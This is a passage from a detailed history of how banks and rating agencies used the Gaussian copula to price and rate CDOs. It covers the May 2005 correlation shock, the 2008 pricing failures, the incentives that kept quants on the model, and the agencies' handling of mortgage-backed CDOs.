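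A harder test is to look for a single distribution of losses that accounts for all the tranche prices together. John Hull and Alan White proposed a method for this in 2006, and Brigo and colleagues applied a version of it to the index tranches. The distribution they found had separate bumps far out among the large losses, including one at about 20 defaults among the 125 companies of the CDX index, whereas the Gaussian copula gives a smooth curve at moderate correlations. They first published such results in 2006, so readers could have seen before the crisis that tranche prices allowed for a mass default. The bumps are not forecasts, because investors demand extra payment for bearing rare, severe losses, which makes the prices overstate their likelihood. The results also concern large companies, not mortgages. And the method handles only one maturity at a time, so the five-year and ten-year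 tranches could still imply different losses over the next five years.

Fitting today's prices also leaves open how they will move tomorrow, as a number of hedge funds found out in May 2005.

### May 2005

Selling so many single-tranche CDOs had left the banks holding a great deal of protection on mezzanine tranches. They would lose money if the price of that protection fell, so they looked for buyers for some of it. Hedge funds bought protection on the mezzanine tranches of the indices and sold protection on the equity tranches, which earned them more than the mezzanine protection cost.

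Whitehouse gives typical figures for the trade, in which a fund agreed to cover the first $10 million of losses on a pool in return for $3.5 million at once and $500,000 a year. The fund then used the model to calculate that it needed $20 million of mezzanine protection, costing $415,000 a year, to offset a general rise in default risk. The fund kept the initial $3.5 million and made another $85,000 each year, as long as nobody defaulted.

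If all the companies became somewhat riskier together, the fund would lose on the equity tranche and gain about as much on the mezzanine. Traders call such a position delta-neutral, but it was still exposed to trouble at one or two companies. In an index of 125 companies, with 40 percent of the debt recovered, each default would cost the fund about $1.6 million of its $10 million, while the mezzanine tranche would be untouched until several companies had failed. In the model's terms, the fund was betting that correlation would not fall.

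On 5 May Standard & Poor's cut General Motors' debt to BB and Ford's to BB+, both below investment grade. The outlook for most other companies stayed about the same. MacKenzie and Spears heard from interviewees that one large hedge fund, whose name they could not confirm, then decided to get out of the trade. To do so it had to buy equity protection, which raised the price of that protection, and sell mezzanine protection, which lowered its price. Other funds with the same trade lost money on both halves, and their attempts to get out pushed prices further in the same directions.

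Within two weeks the initial payment for $10 million of equity protection rose from $3.5 million to about $6.5 million. A fund cancelling its position would therefore lose nearly $3 million on that half of the trade. Whitehouse says the price of the mezzanine protection rose, though much less, while MacKenzie and Spears say it fell, but on either account it failed as a hedge. Hedge funds lost hundreds of millions of dollars in total, though some of this came from a separate bet on General Motors' shares and bonds. GLG Credit Fund told its investors it had lost about 14.5 percent in the month, much of it on synthetic CDOs.

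When banks calculated the correlations implied by the new prices, they found that the skew had steepened sharply. On some days the standard model could not match the prices at all. One quant recalled that mezzanine premiums fell below the lowest figure one of his models could produce, and that people were very upset because "their models simply stopped working". Prices recovered, no large firm went bankrupt, and banks kept using the same model.

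Accounts differ on how far the funds had trusted the model. In May 2005 a banker told Gillian Tett of the Financial Times that people had thought the models "almost infallible". A trader whom MacKenzie interviewed in January 2007 disagreed. "No-one is that stupid," he said, explaining that everyone knew a delta-neutral position was neutral only "if nothing else changes". He had the benefit of hindsight, but MacKenzie and Spears find his account plausible, because there would be no correlation traders if correlation never moved.

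The two men may disagree less than they seem to. GLG's manager, Jean-Michel Hannoun, wrote to his investors that the market's reaction had been too improbable for the fund's risk model to capture. A trader can know that correlation moves and still rely on a calculation that gives a large move almost no chance. He can also fail to ask how many other funds hold the same position and will want to sell on the same day, information that no copula would provide.

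Whitehouse concluded that the episode "wasn't really the fault of the model". He wrote that the model was meant to price tranches, and that users could have changed the assumption that the companies' default risks would move together. This defence is fair but incomplete, because the funds had based their hedge on a model that does not describe how default risks change over time. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned in its annual report that the spring of 2005 might not show how these markets would behave under real stress.

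### When 100 percent was not enough

Real stress came two years later, in the super-senior tranches, the safest ones. For the super-senior tranche of an index to lose money, about a third of the European companies or half of the North American ones would have to go bankrupt. In November 2007, MacKenzie asked an investment banker what could bankrupt half of the North American companies, and the banker could think only of "a revolutionary Marxist government in Washington". By then, the annual cost of protecting $10 million against losses on the tranche had risen from the usual two or three thousand dollars to between twenty and thirty thousand.

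At times the price implied a correlation above 90 percent, as if the failure of one solid company would bring down nearly all the others. MacKenzie thought this utterly implausible and traced much of the rise to the market itself. Investors had sold about $100 billion of super-senior protection through contracts that multiplied their gains and losses, typically by about ten. Once losses reached a set level, these contracts had to be cancelled by buying protection back, and the prospect of so much forced buying unsettled the market. A bank that fitted the model to these prices had to treat these effects as correlation, as it did with the lawyers' fees.

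During 2008 the model often could not match market prices even with a correlation of 100 percent, as happened with the five-year 15–30 percent tranche of the CDX index. The price of the whole index fixes the total expected loss across the tranches. Buyers were paying so much for protection at the very top that little of that loss was left for the 15–30 percent tranche. To reproduce its price, banks had to raise the base correlation at the 30 percent detachment point, but they reached the maximum of 100 percent before the model's premium had fallen far enough.

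A simpler version of the model, which treats all 125 companies as identical, could still match the prices on such days. But banks could not easily use it instead, because they needed a separate hedge for each company.

Part of the trouble came from assuming a fixed recovery rate. If creditors always get back 40 percent, a pool can never lose more than 60 percent of its value, even if every company fails. Protection on the 60–100 percent tranche should then be worthless, but on 25 March 2008 buyers were offering 0.24 percent a year for it on the iTraxx index.

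That same year, quants published a fix that let the recovery rate depend on the common factor, so that creditors get back less when the economy is bad. Moody's records from 1982 to 2004 support this, showing lower recoveries in years with more defaults. The change lets the model produce very large losses, and it moves expected loss towards the top of the ranking without such extreme correlations. With it, the model fitted market prices on most days, but not all. Brigo and colleagues add that the change did not resolve the contradiction within base correlation, which could still produce negative losses.

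In 2009 Brigo and colleagues described base correlation, with such adjustments, as still the main method for pricing synthetic corporate CDOs. MacKenzie and Spears found it still dominant in 2013, in a much smaller market, and knew of only one bank, a minor participant, that had used a radically different model. This evidence is too old to show what dealers use today. By 2009 newer models, including one by Brigo and colleagues, could already fit every tranche and maturity together fairly well. But their model described the losses of the pool as a whole, so a bank could not use it to work out how many swaps to sell on Ford.

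## Why quants who distrusted the model kept using it

Banks kept using the Gaussian copula after it failed to match market prices in 2005 and again in 2008, though many of the quants who ran it had always had a low opinion of it. The main evidence about their opinions comes from two papers that MacKenzie and Spears published in 2014, which draw on 114 interviews with people in the credit derivatives business, including traders, brokers, regulators and rating agency staff. Twenty-nine of the interviews were with quants, and eight of those took place before summer 2007, when the credit crisis began.

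Those eight are the most valuable, because anyone who spoke later had a reason to claim to have seen the trouble coming. The sociologists were studying how correlation had become something people could trade and had not planned to ask whether the model was any good, but five of the eight quants gave an opinion of it anyway.

### Five opinions from before the crisis

The most junior of the five, who worked at a hedge fund, had the most favorable opinion of the Gaussian copula. He praised its flexibility and speed and thought there would "always be a place" for it. But he conceded that it lacked fat tails, meaning that it underestimates how often extreme events happen, and he was trying out a t copula.

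The other four were negative about the Gaussian copula. One had developed a rival model, so he had an obvious interest in criticizing it. When the sociologists asked why he found the Gaussian copula unsatisfactory, he replied, "I shall begin; we shall see if we run out of tape." The remaining three are more credible because they had all helped to develop the Gaussian copula, two of them in important ways. Two of the three were as outspoken as the rival model's developer.

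MacKenzie and Spears conclude that quants were not "model dopes", their name for people who accept whatever a model produces. The conclusion is convincing for these five, but five people are too few to show how common such doubts were. Anonymity probably made them franker, but it prevents anyone from checking whether they said the same things to their employers. MacKenzie and Spears acknowledge that even the earliest interviews may reflect the events of May 2005, so some of the distrust may have been only a year or two old.

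The interviewers may also have influenced what they heard. In October 2006 one of the model's main contributors said that it "became performative", meaning that it predicted prices well because everyone had started using it to set them. "Performative" is a term from MacKenzie's work. In an earlier version of their paper, MacKenzie and Spears remark that by 2006 interviewees commonly looked them up online before the interview, and that the word was prominent on MacKenzie's website. The quant may have borrowed the theory from MacKenzie, though his point may still be right.

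All five complained about the correlation skew. Three also objected that the model's prices did not come from a hedge, which was a serious failing by the standards of their profession. MacKenzie and Spears explain those standards with an example from a textbook by two quants, Martin Baxter and Andrew Rennie. A bookmaker knows that one horse in a two-horse race has a 25 percent chance of winning and the other 75 percent. Customers have bet $5,000 on the first horse and $10,000 on the second. If he sets the odds by the true chances, he breaks even on average but loses $5,000 whenever the first horse wins. If he offers 2–1 against the first horse and 2–1 on the second, he pays out the $15,000 he has taken, whichever horse wins. These odds imply chances of one third and two thirds, which differ from the true chances but leave the bookmaker with no risk.

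Quants in the derivatives departments of banks tried to price every product by finding a hedge that would pay the same and taking the cost of that hedge as the price. The Black-Scholes model gives such a hedge for options, at least in theory, but the Gaussian copula does not. One quant said in January 2007 that the copula worked by consensus, because people put roughly the same inputs into the same model and "everyone kind of agrees on the same price".

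This objection suggests that the quants' knowledge may have been narrow. A quant could find the copula's theory disgraceful without having any view on whether American homeowners would repay their loans, just as a bookmaker who balances his bets needs no opinion about the horses. Of the criticisms that MacKenzie and Spears quote from the five, only the remark about fat tails directly concerns how often disasters happen. The sociologists recall a "certain unease" in many of their interviews from 2006 and early 2007, a sense that something was wrong, though nobody could identify what.

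### A common language

Until about 2005 the quants had no good alternative for CDOs. "So we were on base correlation and grumbling," one of them said. Better candidates then appeared, including a model Baxter published in 2007, which only one bank adopted.

Quants kept using the Gaussian copula partly because traders at different firms needed a common model in order to negotiate. They compared tranches by their implied correlations, which are comparable only if both sides use the same model. An interviewee likened negotiating with different models to a conversation between people who speak different languages. He said traders communicated in numbers from the Gaussian model, whatever models they preferred in private.

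Banks' programs still differed slightly, so the same correlation could give different prices. In 2004 J.P. Morgan tried to fix this by offering other firms a spreadsheet containing Vasicek's large-pool formula. One of the team said that if everyone used it, "it didn't matter whether it was a good model or not". J.P. Morgan meant the formula only for quoting prices, but its American rivals told people that the bank had an inaccurate model. Others complained that the formula gave the same hedge for every company in a pool. The plan failed in the United States, and by 2006 traders were giving up quoting index tranches by correlation.

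They still used correlation to negotiate more complex deals, where it had a practical advantage. For example, two firms agreeing on a deal at five in the afternoon could fix the implied correlation at 12 percent and calculate the price the next morning from that morning's swap prices. The need for a common language helped keep the model in use in one part of the market, but it doesn't explain well why banks also used the model to value everything they held.

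### Five million dollars on the first day

Bonuses explain more of why quants kept using the model. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for $100 million that is worth $95 million according to the bank's model, so the bank expects to make $5 million. If the accountants let the trader book all of it at once, as Day 1 profit, the whole $5 million counts towards this year's bonus. If they spread it over the life of the deal, $500,000 counts each year. Interviewees said many traders would leave their bank within five years. A trader who did would have been credited with at most $2.5 million.

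The $95 million comes from the model, so an error in the model can lead the bank to record a profit that does not exist. If the deal eventually costs the bank $102 million, the bank has lost $2 million, but it has already paid a bonus on a $5 million gain. The loss may appear only after the trader has left.

The margins had once been much wider. One interviewee said that in the market's early years, traders often sold deals at 100 that their own bank's system valued at about 70, and that a single trade could bring in $20 million in profit. By 2004, credit derivatives such as CDOs produced as much as a third of investment banks' revenue from bonds and similar products.

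Banks could largely choose when to book such profits until 2001, when the energy company Enron, which had booked them indiscriminately on its own contracts, went bankrupt. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the following year. The surviving audit firms saw how dangerous the practice could be for them and became stricter about two things.

Auditors wanted the inputs to a valuation to be observable. The correlation between share prices, which many banks had used in the late 1990s, was easy to challenge, and a 2005 textbook said it had "no theoretical justification". The index tranches provided an observable figure, their implied correlation, and interviewees told MacKenzie and Spears that this was a major reason banks had created them. But the auditors accepted the figure partly because it came from the model that everyone used. In May 2007, one interviewee said of the auditors' visits,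 "We have to be market-standard." Even at a bank that had adopted a different model, the finance department checked the Gaussian base correlations for reference.

Auditors also wanted to know that later price movements would not wipe out the profit, so the trader had to show that he had hedged the deal. (Banks held back part of the profit as a reserve, since no hedge is perfect.) The bank's risk controllers, who could stop a trader from trading, almost always used the standard Gaussian copula to calculate how large a hedge should be. A trader who used another model would buy different hedges, and the controllers would see him as taking unhedged risks.

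One quant told MacKenzie and Spears that a model's most important role in investment banking was as "a device for being able to book P&L", or profit and loss. He said that if a bank had no model that let it book profit on a ten-year trade immediately, all its traders would leave for competitors. In *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game* (2012), Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who belonged to Occupy Wall Street's Alternative Banking group, welcomed their research for its attention to "the politics of being a quant", which she thought too few people noticed.

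### The cost of a better model

The same quant imagined inventing a "fantastic" model for CDOs. He could not simply make a fortune with it, because he would have to hedge his trades in a market where others still set prices with the Gaussian copula.

The earlier example of a hedge on Ford shows the difficulty. The bank had bought protection on a tranche and, following the standard model, sold credit default swaps on $300,000 of Ford's debt. Suppose a better model gives $200,000 as the right amount, and the bank uses that instead. When Ford's finances improve slightly, other banks still reprice the tranche with the old model, and the protection loses $300 in market value. The smaller hedge gains only $200, so the bank records a $100 loss even though its hedge is better. It would record a gain if Ford's finances got worse, but risk controllers expect steady results from a hedged position, and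 prices can move in one direction for a long time.

The quant thought he might lose money for years and be proved right only long after he had left the bank. The alternative was to use what he called "an irrational hedge", which he knew was wrong but which fitted everyone else's prices. MacKenzie and Spears date the thought experiment to November 2007 but soon afterwards seem to place it in an interview of January 2007, so it is unclear whether he said this before the crisis.

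A monthly price comparison called Totem gave banks another reason to conform. Markit, the leading supplier of data on credit derivatives, sent trading desks a set of imaginary CDOs to price. A quant at each desk returned the prices and received everyone else's with the names removed. If his prices were too far from the average, he received nothing, because Markit suspected such desks of trying to manipulate the result. An interviewee said his bank's finance department was "pleased" as long as his prices were close to the average, and the easiest way to keep them close was to use the same model as everyone else with similar inputs.

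Totem was useful for catching a trader who exaggerated the value of his own positions, but it could not reveal a mistake that all the desks were making. If one desk had corrected the mistake, its prices would have looked suspicious because they differed from everyone else's.

J.P. Morgan gave in to the same pressure. It invented base correlation and proposed it to the market, but only began using it to value its own positions about a year later, "because everyone else did", according to one interviewee. Traders needed to predict the next day's prices, and the best guide was the model other traders would use to set them.

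Brigo and colleagues give more ordinary reasons for the model's survival. Besides the difficulty of working out a hedge for each company, they point to the cost of replacing a model already built into a bank's software. A new model must run fast enough for daily use, stay stable in unusual markets and work with the bank's other systems, and most of the alternatives were prototypes that nobody had tested to that standard. These obstacles would exist even in a bank that paid no bonuses. One bank did overcome them and run Baxter's model, which starts from the individual companies. Both accounts are probably right. Replacing the model was expensive, and the people who would have had to argue for it could expect trouble from auditors and risk controllers if they succeeded.

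### What was already in print

Published work confirms that specialists knew about the model's faults. Brigo and his co-authors, quants themselves, wrote to defend their profession, partly in response to a 2009 Financial Times article whose author wondered why nobody seemed to have noticed the weaknesses. Their motives matter less than they would in an interview, because anyone can check the dates of the publications they cite.

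In 2006 Merrill Lynch hosted a one-day conference in London called "Credit Correlation: Life after Copulas". People in the industry organised it and wrote most of the chapters in the book that followed in 2007. Also in 2006, Brigo and his co-authors posted a paper online in which they called implied correlation "a paradigm to be handled with care". They cite at least five alternative models from that year alone. Even though it had hosted the conference, Merrill Lynch later lost $26 billion on mortgage securities known as ABS CDOs.

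Most of the faults that Brigo and colleagues list concern synthetic CDOs of company debt, in particular whether one model can match the prices of all the tranches and describe how losses develop over time. Banks had studied those products closely. But little research existed on CDOs that held actual debts, and banks typically valued these CDOs with a single default rate or other "very primitive assumptions".

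Brigo and his co-authors say the problem with mortgage securities was often "in the data rather than in the models". They had seen the offering document for a huge pool of home loans in which more than 2 percent of the properties were of unknown type. Fraud could also distort the figures. A quant would not have learned about these data problems from papers on the failings of base correlation.

Duffie's warnings against using the copula for valuation or risk management were more general, since those two uses cover nearly everything banks wanted it for. Salmon paraphrases the warnings, and he published them after the crash without naming the banks or the callers. If his account is accurate, a leading academic had told people at several banks not to rely on the formula. But they had called him to find out exactly what it was, so the calls are also evidence that they didn't understand it.

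### Who else knew

Salmon says that managers who did not understand the model, rather than quants, made the big decisions about where to invest. He adds that these managers could not follow the quants' arguments with one another and were making too much money to stop.

This is not true of all managers. JPMorgan's head of market risk, for example, had denied thinking the model was omniscient. But the banker who spoke of "almost infallible" models in May 2005 was describing a different attitude, and no survey shows which was more common. Senior managers may have known in general that models are imperfect without knowing how much a wrong correlation could change the value of a senior tranche.

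The model may have reassured people who could not judge it. A derivatives specialist told MacKenzie in January 2009 that trading CDOs "had all the appearance of a derivative business", with parameters people could discuss under familiar names such as correlation. He and other quants thought the resemblance was superficial, but he said it "did give people some comfort".

The quants whom MacKenzie and Spears describe worked mostly with company debt, in the derivatives departments of investment banks. ABS CDOs were often handled by other groups, such as the mortgage specialists, who in one interviewee's words had "different roles and different attitudes". Another quant said that the products behind the catastrophic losses were "either less quanted or not quanted at all". The corporate-debt quants' distrust of the Gaussian copula is therefore weak evidence of how the groups handling ABS CDOs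 viewed it.

Some of the people who put ABS CDOs together had not considered whether to trust the model. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed them which correlation model it had used, and the man stared at him blankly. The firm had no model of its own. MacKenzie and Spears write that participants in this market had in effect "outsourced" the analysis to the rating agencies. A manager who had done that is unlikely to have weighed the formula's faults and decided to accept them, and an investor who bought a tranche for its AAA rating is even less likely to have done so.

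Some analysts at the agencies themselves understood that recent history was a poor guide. Brigo and colleagues quote an April 2007 report on a type of leveraged investment in corporate credit, in which Fitch wrote that the previous ten years "by no means marked a high investment grade stress". The quotation is about company debt, so it does not show that the committees rating mortgage CDOs had the same doubt about the years of rising house prices.

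## How rating agencies applied the model to mortgage securities

CDO prospectuses typically made the sale conditional on minimum ratings from named agencies, so arrangers designed each deal around the ratings it would get. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) draws on technical reports, the trade press and interviews with 77 people in the business to trace how the agencies rated ABS CDOs. Sixteen of the interviewees had worked for a rating agency, mostly on CDOs rather than on mortgage securities.

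### The first rating

An arranger might build a CDO from a hundred BBB tranches, each from a different pool of subprime mortgages. The agency's ABS group would already have rated these tranches without using a copula. At Standard & Poor's, the group estimated how many borrowers would default in another Great Depression. If the estimate was 10 percent for a benchmark pool of good mortgages, it might be 40 percent for a subprime pool, after adjusting for borrowers' credit scores and the size of their loans relative to house values. A tranche qualified for AAA if it could withstand that many defaults, and about four-fifths of a typical subprime deal qualified. The BBB tranches, near the bottom of the deal, only had to withstand a milder slump.

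The group dealt with correlation indirectly. Its assumption of a slump as bad as the Depression already accounted for many borrowers defaulting for the same reason, and the analysts treated anything else that might happen to each borrower as independent. They also required more protection for pools concentrated in one region. The main subprime lenders, which operated nationwide, avoided this penalty by spreading their pools across the country as widely as they could. The risk of a slump in one city therefore mostly averaged out within each pool, but the risk that house prices would fall everywhere remained.

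### The second rating

Each of the three agencies had a separate group that rated CDOs. For CDOs of company debt, this group used the corporate bond analysts' ratings of the companies. It treated ABS CDOs the same way, accepting the ABS group's ratings without looking at the mortgages. The agencies adopted this arrangement, apparently with little argument, and it saved them a great deal of work.

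The CDO group needed three figures for each security in the pool: its chance of default, the share of their money that investors would recover after a default, and its correlation with the other securities. The group's software then simulated the pool's losses, and the results determined how large the AAA tranche could be.

Rating agencies based each security's assumed chance of default on its rating. Very few asset-backed securities had ever defaulted, so Standard & Poor's started from the default record of company debt and adjusted it. In June 2006 its software gave a BBB asset-backed security a 0.488 percent chance of defaulting within three years.

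Correlation was harder to estimate. Few asset-backed securities had defaulted, and they had no share prices to compare. Until February 2007 there was also no market in index tranches from which to infer a correlation. CDO Evaluator, the software that Standard & Poor's released in November 2001, used a correlation of 0.3 for two securities from the same sector, such as subprime mortgages, and for two companies in the same industry.

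An interviewee told MacKenzie that Standard & Poor's chose a correlation of 0.3 for companies partly because it gave similar results to an older rule of thumb. Under that rule, the agency lowered the rating of every debt in any industry that made up more than 8 percent of a pool. MacKenzie's sources disagree about whether the agency also had a statistical basis for using 0.3 on asset-backed securities. One says the agency tried to estimate the correlation but had too little data for a reliable answer.

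A correlation of 0.3 looked cautious at the time. One statistical estimate put the average correlation of losses on pools of American mortgages at 0.06 between 1995 and 2002, though house prices rose almost continuously in those years. Subprime mortgage securities also made up only 30 to 40 percent of the typical ABS CDO in 2001, so the correlation between different sectors, which Standard & Poor's set at 0.1, mattered at least as much. MacKenzie found nobody who clearly foresaw the consequences of using 0.3.

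The other two agencies relied on judgment as well:

| Agency | Gaussian copula software | Correlation between two subprime securities | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard & Poor's | CDO Evaluator, November 2001 | 0.3 | Earlier practice, limited data |
| Fitch | Vector, July 2003 | about 0.55 | Expert judgment |
| Moody's | CDOROM, May 2004 | 0.22, or about 0.32 if issued in the same year | Past rating changes, adjusted by judgment |

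Vasicek's large-pool formula shows roughly how much the size of the AAA tranche depended on the correlation. Suppose each security has the 0.488 percent chance of default that Standard & Poor's assumed for BBB, the AAA tranche may have at most the 0.008 percent chance it assumed for AAA, and investors recover nothing after a default. The AAA tranche can then make up at most 73 percent of the CDO if the correlation is 0.3, 45 percent if it is 0.5, and 4 percent if it is 0.8. The agencies' software was more elaborate, but one of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage securities unprofitable to create.

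### Which formula the agencies used

Before CDOROM, Moody's had a method of its own, the binomial expansion technique, which dates from the mid-1990s. Its analysts gave each pool a "diversity score", the number of independent securities that would carry about the same risk. Suppose a pool of 100 securities, each with a 5 percent chance of default, has a diversity score of 10. The analysts replaced it with an imaginary pool of ten equal, independent securities, each with the same 5 percent chance. The probability that j of them default is:

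P(j defaults) = [10! / (j!(10−j)!)] × 0.05ʲ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ʲ

With a diversity score of 10, more than a fifth of the pool defaults if at least three of the ten model securities do, which has a probability of 1.2 percent. With a score of 5, the probability is 2.3 percent. If the original 100 securities were truly independent, it would be practically zero. A low score therefore raises the probability of large losses much as a high correlation does, but without a bell curve. Moody's adopted the Gaussian copula later than its rivals and only partly, so the formula Salmon wrote about cannot account for all of Moody's CDO ratings.

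Most of the agencies' copula models were not Li's. The original CDO Evaluator covered the whole life of a deal in one step and simulated whether each security would default but not when, so it was closer to CreditMetrics than to Li's model. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that the agencies had only partly adopted models like Li's by the time of the crisis, and that Salmon was "quite wrong" to focus on him. This is a better defence of Li than of the formula, because the agencies' software still relied on correlated normal scores.

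Fitch's Vector model covered several periods but simulated each year separately. As far as MacKenzie could tell, a terrible economy in one simulated year had no effect on the next. A security that survived the first year began the second with what an interviewee called a "clean slate". Real recessions can last longer than a year, and treating each year separately made very large numbers of defaults less common in the simulations. Fitch's correlation of 0.55 may therefore have been no stricter in practice than the 0.3 used by Standard & Poor's. Fitch's influence was also declining. In 2006–07 it rated only about 15 percent of CDOs, while Moody's and Standard & Poor's each rated at least 85 percent.

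### Counting diversification twice

Pooling company bonds reduces risk because a company can fail for reasons of its own, such as fraud or a bad product. But the BBB tranche of a nationwide mortgage pool fails mainly when defaults are high across the country, and most of the other ninety-nine tranches in the CDO's pool would then fail too. The ABS group had already allowed for diversification when it rated each tranche, and the CDO group allowed for it again by assuming a correlation of only 0.3 between tranches. The agencies thus often counted twice the benefit of diversification, which MacKenzie calls a "free lunch".

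The ABS group's own test would have given a very different result if applied to the whole CDO. In a slump as bad as the Depression, the AAA tranches of the mortgage pools should survive and most of the BBB tranches should fail. A CDO made of those BBB tranches would then have very little income, so its AAA tranche would probably fail in the conditions that a AAA rating is meant to withstand. MacKenzie found no case of an agency doing this calculation, which would have required combining the loan records from all the pools and starting again whenever the CDO's manager replaced a security.

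Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency tried a simpler version out of curiosity. They applied Vasicek's model directly to the mortgages, using a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4, chosen to match the typical ratings of the tranches. They divided the simulated losses at random among the mortgage pools and recorded how often the BBB tranches failed together. The correlation between the tranches was about 0.8. But the specialists were not responsible for rating ABS CDOs at the time, they thought their method was simplistic, and they never wrote it up.

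This account rests on an anonymous interviewee's memory, but it matters to the question of whether the formula was at fault. The specialists used the oldest and simplest Gaussian copula, and it produced an alarming result once they applied it to mortgages instead of ratings.

The agencies already took this approach with CDO-squareds, whose pools consist of tranches from other CDOs of company debt. The same group rated both layers, so it merged all the underlying companies into one pool and ran the model on that. As a result, arrangers found CDO-squareds less profitable, and the market stayed far smaller than the one for ABS CDOs. MacKenzie takes this contrast as evidence that the division between departments mattered, not only the agencies' desire for fees, since they could have earned fees by rating CDO-squareds leniently too.

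The same separation existed in banks. In late 2006, a group of traders at Morgan Stanley was betting that BBB subprime securities would default. To cover the cost of that bet, they sold at least $16 billion of protection on the top AAA tranches of ABS CDOs, whose pools consisted largely of the same kind of BBB securities. If the securities in those pools defaulted together, which the traders' own pessimism implied was likely, the AAA tranches would fail too. MacKenzie says a trader in corporate debt would have seen immediately that the position was a huge bet on correlation.

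### How far off the default rates were

The default probabilities turned out to be wrong too. MacKenzie compares the three-year figures that Standard & Poor's was using in June 2006 with what had happened by July 2009 to subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007:

| Original rating | Assumed chance of default | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
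| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

All these securities went through the same slump, so the 56 percent default rate does not mean that a BBB security had a 56 percent chance of default from the start. If correlation is high, a small chance of default for each security can still produce a huge wave of defaults. The large-pool formula can help separate the error in the default probability from the error in the correlation. If the 0.488 percent probability was right and the correlation was 0.3, at least 56 percent of a pool would default about once in 2.7 million three-year periods. With a correlation of 0.8, this would happen about once in 660 periods, or roughly 2,000 years. That is far less absurd, but still hard to believe for a fall in house prices after a long boom, so both inputs were probably wrong.

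### Gaming the software

Arrangers could download CDO Evaluator and the other agencies' equivalents, so they could test a pool before submitting it. This made it easy to design a CDO to do well in the models without making it any safer. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the pool with the highest yield that would still support a large enough AAA tranche. A third worked for a firm that had developed such a program and sold it to investment banks.

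Suppose two BBB subprime securities pay 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate. Investors demand more from the second because they think it is riskier, but the rating software assigns both the same 0.488 percent chance of default. By choosing the second, the arranger gets the same AAA tranche and an extra percentage point of income. Even if the 0.488 percent estimate was fair for BBB securities in general, it was too low for a pool chosen for the highest yields. According to MacKenzie, hedge funds that wanted to bet against subprime mortgages also influenced the choice of securities in some deals.

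Demand from CDOs also changed the mortgage market. BBB tranches had been the hardest part of a mortgage deal to sell, and their buyers were often careful. Some had their own models of mortgage default. They could ask for the electronic records of the loans, spend up to a week on them, and demand changes to the pool before buying. By 2006 CDOs were buying about 90 percent of new BBB subprime tranches. CDO managers often had less than a day to look at a deal. Some tried to avoid the worst lenders, but managers earned no fees unless they filled their CDO's pool.

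The default records the agencies relied on came from a time when careful buyers could still reject bad loans. CDOs with AAA ratings based on those records drove the careful buyers out, which let lenders sell worse loans. MacKenzie calls this only a plausible hypothesis, because lending standards also fell for other reasons, and unemployment and falling house prices caused many of the defaults.

Correlation rose as well, because the pools became less varied. By 2004 subprime mortgage securities commonly made up three-quarters or more of an ABS CDO. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) examined 534 ABS CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007. On average, 70 percent of their assets were securities backed by home loans, and another 19 percent were tranches of other CDOs that depended on housing. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006, so most borrowers had taken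 out their loans near the top of the market.

The agencies assumed that mortgage securities rarely defaulted and that their defaults were only modestly correlated. Arrangers built so many CDOs on those assumptions that they helped cause many defaults at the same time. MacKenzie and Spears call this process "counterperformative", meaning that using the model made it less accurate. Arrangers could have done the same with a t copula if the agencies had published it with similar inputs, because an arranger only needs to know the rating test in advance.

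### When the agency overrode its model

An agency's committee could also give a rating that its software did not support. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, looked for such ratings among 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They used records from one of the three big agencies, which they did not name, and compared the AAA share allowed under the agency's model with the share the agency granted.

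In their 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang ran their own simple Gaussian copula simulation. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the rating agency's model, so the agency's model was fairly standard. But that model's results had a correlation of only 0.49 with the share of each deal that the agency rated AAA. The agency rated a larger share AAA than its model allowed in 84 percent of cases, and the difference averaged 12.1 percentage points across all the deals.

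The agency exceeded its model's AAA share by the most in deals where that share was lowest. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model-calculated shares, the model's average was 42.6 percent, but the agency rated an average of 69.4 percent AAA. In the fifth with the highest, the agency rated 85.3 percent AAA, almost exactly the share the model calculated.

Griffin and Tang found that insurance, other protections and the manager's experience did not explain the adjustments. Such factors can give an analyst good reason to depart from a model, for instance if the software leaves out a deal's insurance. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades.

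Griffin and Tang also found that, until March 2007, only 1.4 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met the agency's own published limit on the default risk of a AAA tranche. More than nine in ten met only the limit for AA. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its limits, the AAA tranches would have had an average rating of BBB.

These results are evidence against the agency's judgment, but they do not show that its model was accurate. The sample includes several kinds of CDO, and for a CDO of BBB mortgage securities, even a 42.6 percent AAA share would be far too large if the true correlation was 0.8. Overriding the model added to any errors already in its inputs.

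### Shopping for ratings

Arrangers paid for the ratings and could choose the agency, so they had reason to pick the most lenient one. To test for this, Benmelech and Dlugosz compared downgrades up to January 2008 across 30,499 tranches, most of them mortgage securities that CDOs had bought. After controlling for the type of security and year of issue, they found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three. The risk was highest for tranches rated only by Standard & Poor's. Among tranches initially rated AAA, those with a single rating were 13.8 points more likely to be downgraded, regardless of which agency had rated them.

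This fits the idea that an arranger who shows only one rating has left out less favourable ones. But that practice cannot explain much of the crisis, because only 6 percent of the tranches in the sample, and less than 1 percent of the CDO tranches, had a single rating. The pattern is also reversed in the raw figures, where agencies downgraded 13 percent of the tranches with one rating and 22 percent of those with three, perhaps because complicated securities tended to get more ratings.

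*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. Rating shopping alone cannot explain this. The two agencies often disagreed about correlations, and even about the quality of the assets, yet they usually gave AAA to exactly the same share of the deal. The paper also found that an agency tended to adjust its ratings beyond what its own model supported when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. The agencies seem to have made these adjustments to keep the business, so a second rating gave investors little protection. Like Griffin and Tang's results, this suggests that the problem was agencies overriding their models rather than the formula.

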